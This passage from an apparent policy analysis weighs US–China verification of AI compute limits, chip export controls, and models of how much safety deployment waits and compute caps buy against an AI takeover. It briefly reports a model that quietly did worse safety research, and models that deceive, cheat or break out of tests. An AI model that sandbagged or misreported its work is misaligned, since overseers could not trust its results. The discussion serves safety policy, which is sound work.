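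The two governments could adopt a cruder rule that lets a developer run a new model on no more than 1,000 chips for the first 60 days, for any purpose. Inspectors would count chips instead of judging what the work was for, and the company would have enough capacity for safety tests. General release would also have to wait, since serving millions of customers takes far more chips. Inspectors would still need reliable chip records to identify which model was running, and the company could still do some very valuable research on 1,000 chips.

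### Where arms control is a poor guide

Arms control shows that rivals can verify a limit without trusting each other. The American and Soviet governments counted each other's missile launchers in the 1970s largely with satellites, and chose limits that satellites could check. A cap on large training runs would likewise limit something that rivals could check.

Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can serve hospitals and also train a forbidden model. People can also copy a model in minutes and send it abroad over a network. And a hidden model, unlike a hidden missile, might help its owner design a better one, so a violation that inspectors found after six months could already have changed who was ahead.

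Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because chemical plants also make useful products. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare relevant plants and accept routine inspections. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government is diplomatically risky, especially when the evidence comes from spies. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections might face the same problem, so routine inspections would be much more dependable.

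### Export controls

The United States already restricts China's access to the chips that a joint agreement would have to count. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and that they needed a licence to buy it. Chinese companies could get round such restrictions by renting computers in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described a new rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

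Data centres that use controlled American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

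Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the United States seeks cooperation on safety, and he has praised the White House for setting up the incident channel. The controls support pacing because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. If they stretched a six-month lead to twelve months, American developers could go at half the Chinese pace for two years instead of one before losing the lead. Bessent also wants to protect the lead. He calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, and has not suggested using any of it for a slowdown.

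The opposing worry is that China will not cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the fragile détente. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. The controls have not stopped the talks so far, since Xi called for coordination on AI safety the day the new rule took effect. But Xi gave up nothing by making that call, and he might ask for much more before accepting foreign inspectors or a limit on training.

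Export controls can both help and hinder verification. The American government learns from licences and sales reports where chips go and who uses them, which is a start on a register. But Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. The more they succeed, the fewer of China's chips will come from suppliers the United States can monitor, and the more a register will depend on what Beijing declares. The controls may therefore allow more time for pacing now but make a joint agreement harder to check later.

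That is a reason to use them in bargaining while China still wants American chips. Washington could offer to license more chips for data centres that accept inspections and keep records of large training runs. The extra computing power would help China narrow the American lead, so the offer makes sense only if the inspections are good enough to enforce a limit on both countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, but Trump has taken what Bessent calls a "very firm line" on chips.

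## How much safety does a delay buy?

A longer lead over China, or an agreement with it, would let American developers slow down. Whether slowing down made AI safer would depend on how much time a waiting period really added and what people did with that time.

### What a wait changes in the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the improvement loop with four quantities. It measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen.

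- The gain, *a*, is how much a better model could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- The closure, *χ*, is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model.
- The difficulty, *σ*, is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.
- The delay, *τ*, is the time between an improvement in a model and the faster research that results from it.

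The first three combine into a reproduction number, *R* = *χa*/*σ*. Each improvement leads to a bigger one if *R* is above 1, and the effects fade if it is below 1.

One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a gain of 3, a closure of one half and a difficulty of 2. With these values, if an improvement makes the research tasks about 10% cheaper, the better model raises research productivity by about 16%, but using up the easiest ideas lowers it by about 18%. *R* is 0.75, so the effect fades. If the company learned to use more of its models' work and closure rose to 0.8, the boost would be about 27% and *R* would be 1.2, so the effect would grow.

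A waiting period lengthens the delay, *τ*, which is not in the formula for *R*, so it can't turn a self-sustaining loop into one that dies out, but it does limit the loop's speed. However many chips or researchers a company adds, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each delay, which is a rate of ln *R*/*τ*. With an *R* of 1.5 and a delay of 180 days, the effect can grow at most 2.3-fold in a year, and adding a 60-day wait would cut that maximum to 1.9-fold. With a delay of only 30 days, the same wait would cut the maximum from about 140-fold to about fivefold.

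Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is slightly off, because a control rod absorbs neutrons and so lowers a nuclear reactor's reproduction number. To do the same to AI research, a rule would have to reduce the gain or the closure, for example by holding back AI-written work until people understood it, as comprehension audits might.

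Nobody has measured the gain, closure or difficulty at a real developer. Burtsev also points out that fast progress does not prove that *R* is above 1, so METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic does not settle whether it is. *R* can also fall below 1 without any rule, as the ideas in a line of research run out.

### Six generations of models

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build its next model, and each later model takes two thirds as long as the one before it. Six generations would take about 328 days. The table shows what happens if all capabilities research stops for a fixed wait in each generation.

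| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 134 | 180 | 210 |
| 2 | 80 | 94 | 140 | 170 |
| 3 | 53 | 67 | 113 | 143 |
| 4 | 36 | 50 | 96 | 126 |
| 5 | 24 | 38 | 84 | 114 |
| 6 | 16 | 30 | 76 | 106 |
| All six, before rounding | 328 | 412 | 688 | 868 |

The waits add 84, 360 and 540 days in total. Because the cycles shorten, a 60-day wait makes the first generation take 50% longer, but the sixth almost five times as long. The last three generations, which have the most capable models, take 75 days without a wait and 255 days with a 60-day wait. If the cycles kept shrinking at this rate forever, any number of generations would fit into 360 days without a wait, whereas a 60-day wait would allow at most six a year.

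These additions are upper bounds, because research would continue with the previous model. If it continued at three quarters of its usual speed, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 15 days.

Gould and Bostock tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37, both well under half the simple sum of the waits. Lifland expects waits of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. The agreement is weak confirmation, since both estimates come from the same project's modelling. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining delays progress by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

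Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days per model would gain Anthropic at most 84 days, supposing it is six generations away from AI it could no longer stop. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no ideas are stored up that would speed up work afterwards. He also warns that six generations may be far too many. With three, the most Anthropic could gain would be 42 days. He is right that 14 days per model adds very little time, but his figure can't be used to judge the much longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

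A cap on compute could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy. A cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag matters most later, when cycles are short. This is one reason elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two.

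### What people could do with the time

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. His main mechanism would probably not provide the time he says is needed unless the agency extended the wait well beyond 60 days.

Amodei's argument that extra time is more useful now than in 2023 is stronger. He writes that the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. When a model attacks the wrong target, as OpenAI's did in July, alignment researchers can now look for the cause, retrain the model and test whether the problem is gone.

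In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that the value of a delay depends heavily on whether safety research succeeds. The paper treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. Stopping development for a month lets that stock grow, but it also exposes people to the current model for a month longer. The stop is worthwhile only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

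Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's formula gives these chances if all capabilities research stops at the beginning and then follows its original course:

| Later danger removed by a month of safety research | Two-month stop | Twelve-month stop |
|---|---|---|
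| 8.3% | 69% | 40% |
| 4.2% | 72% | 57% |
| None | 75% | 76% |

The table is useful for the differences between its rows, but its figures are not forecasts. The 75% is one group's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan chose 8.3% to match the same group's judgement that a twelve-month stop would lead to 40%. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and if safety research achieves nothing, a year's delay makes things slightly worse.

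The model can also test Amodei's point about 2023. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn from the earliest models stops being useful by the end. The best time to start a year-long stop then moves from the beginning to the ninth month. But starting in the ninth month only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%, so waiting for better models to study gains little. Stopping too late is worse, because the AI already in use becomes so dangerous. At the usual rate of safety research, another month's pause after about month 16 does more harm than good in the model.

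### Why the time may achieve less

A waiting period does not by itself move anyone to safety work. If a company's researchers spend the wait using the current model to improve the next one, the company loses some speed and learns nothing about safety. Anthropic is moving some staff to safety work, but extra people and chips have diminishing returns. Gan assumes that using all of a company's compute for safety, 20 times the usual amount, would make safety research only 2.7 times as fast.

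A company can get some of the benefit without a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that takes the extra compute for safety from customers rather than from capabilities research. In the same scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, provided that the company does much of the safety work early. Customers get slower or scarcer service, but every new capability arrives on its original date.

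Short tests may miss failures that appear only when many agents work together, or when a model works for a long time or remembers earlier tasks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore proposes starting with a minimum test period of 10 days and possibly raising it to 90 as models improve. AI could help with the testing, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

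If only one company waits, its rivals may use the time to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one of three competing companies slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace. Foreign rivals may be less of a problem than America's lead of a few months suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. Both arguments support a national rule, but neither addresses the risk that a company slowing alone would lose ground to an American rival, as Anthropic might to Google.

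Progress may also be faster after a wait, because companies keep installing chips during it. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A company that stopped for the first year and then returned to its usual share of compute would reach the most capable AI in about 23 months instead of 18, a delay of only about five months. It would also go through the most dangerous stages faster than if it had never stopped. Safety researchers would still get the year to work, but they would have less time to study each of the later models. A cap on compute that continued after the wait would reduce this problem.

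### How to tell whether a delay worked

A year without accidents would be very weak evidence. If a year included six generations, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident, it would pass without one 89% of the time. Halving the risk would raise that only to 94%. The number of safety staff is not much better evidence, because it measures effort rather than results.

Evaluators should first check whether the wait caused a delay. They could record how long each new model took to affect research on its successor, which is the delay in Burtsev's model. If that time did not change, or if researchers made nearly as much progress with the old model, the wait added very little safety.

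Developers could better judge how much safety a delay buys by tracking the flaws that testers find during it. For each serious flaw, the developer could record the day testers found it, whether it would otherwise have affected the next model, and whether the fix still worked on tests not used to design it. A longer wait would add little if testers found almost everything in the first ten days, but 60 days would be too short if they were still finding serious flaws on day 55.

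A developer could also plant ten flaws in a model without telling the testers what they were. If the testers found four of the ten within 14 days and eight within 60, that would be good evidence for waiting longer, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

The strongest evidence that a delay improves safety would come from outsiders testing the next generation of models and finding that those built after a wait deceive, cheat and break out of tests less often than equally capable models built without one. An agency could assign shorter and longer waits at random to separate their effect from other improvements, but with so few frontier models, a clear answer would take years.
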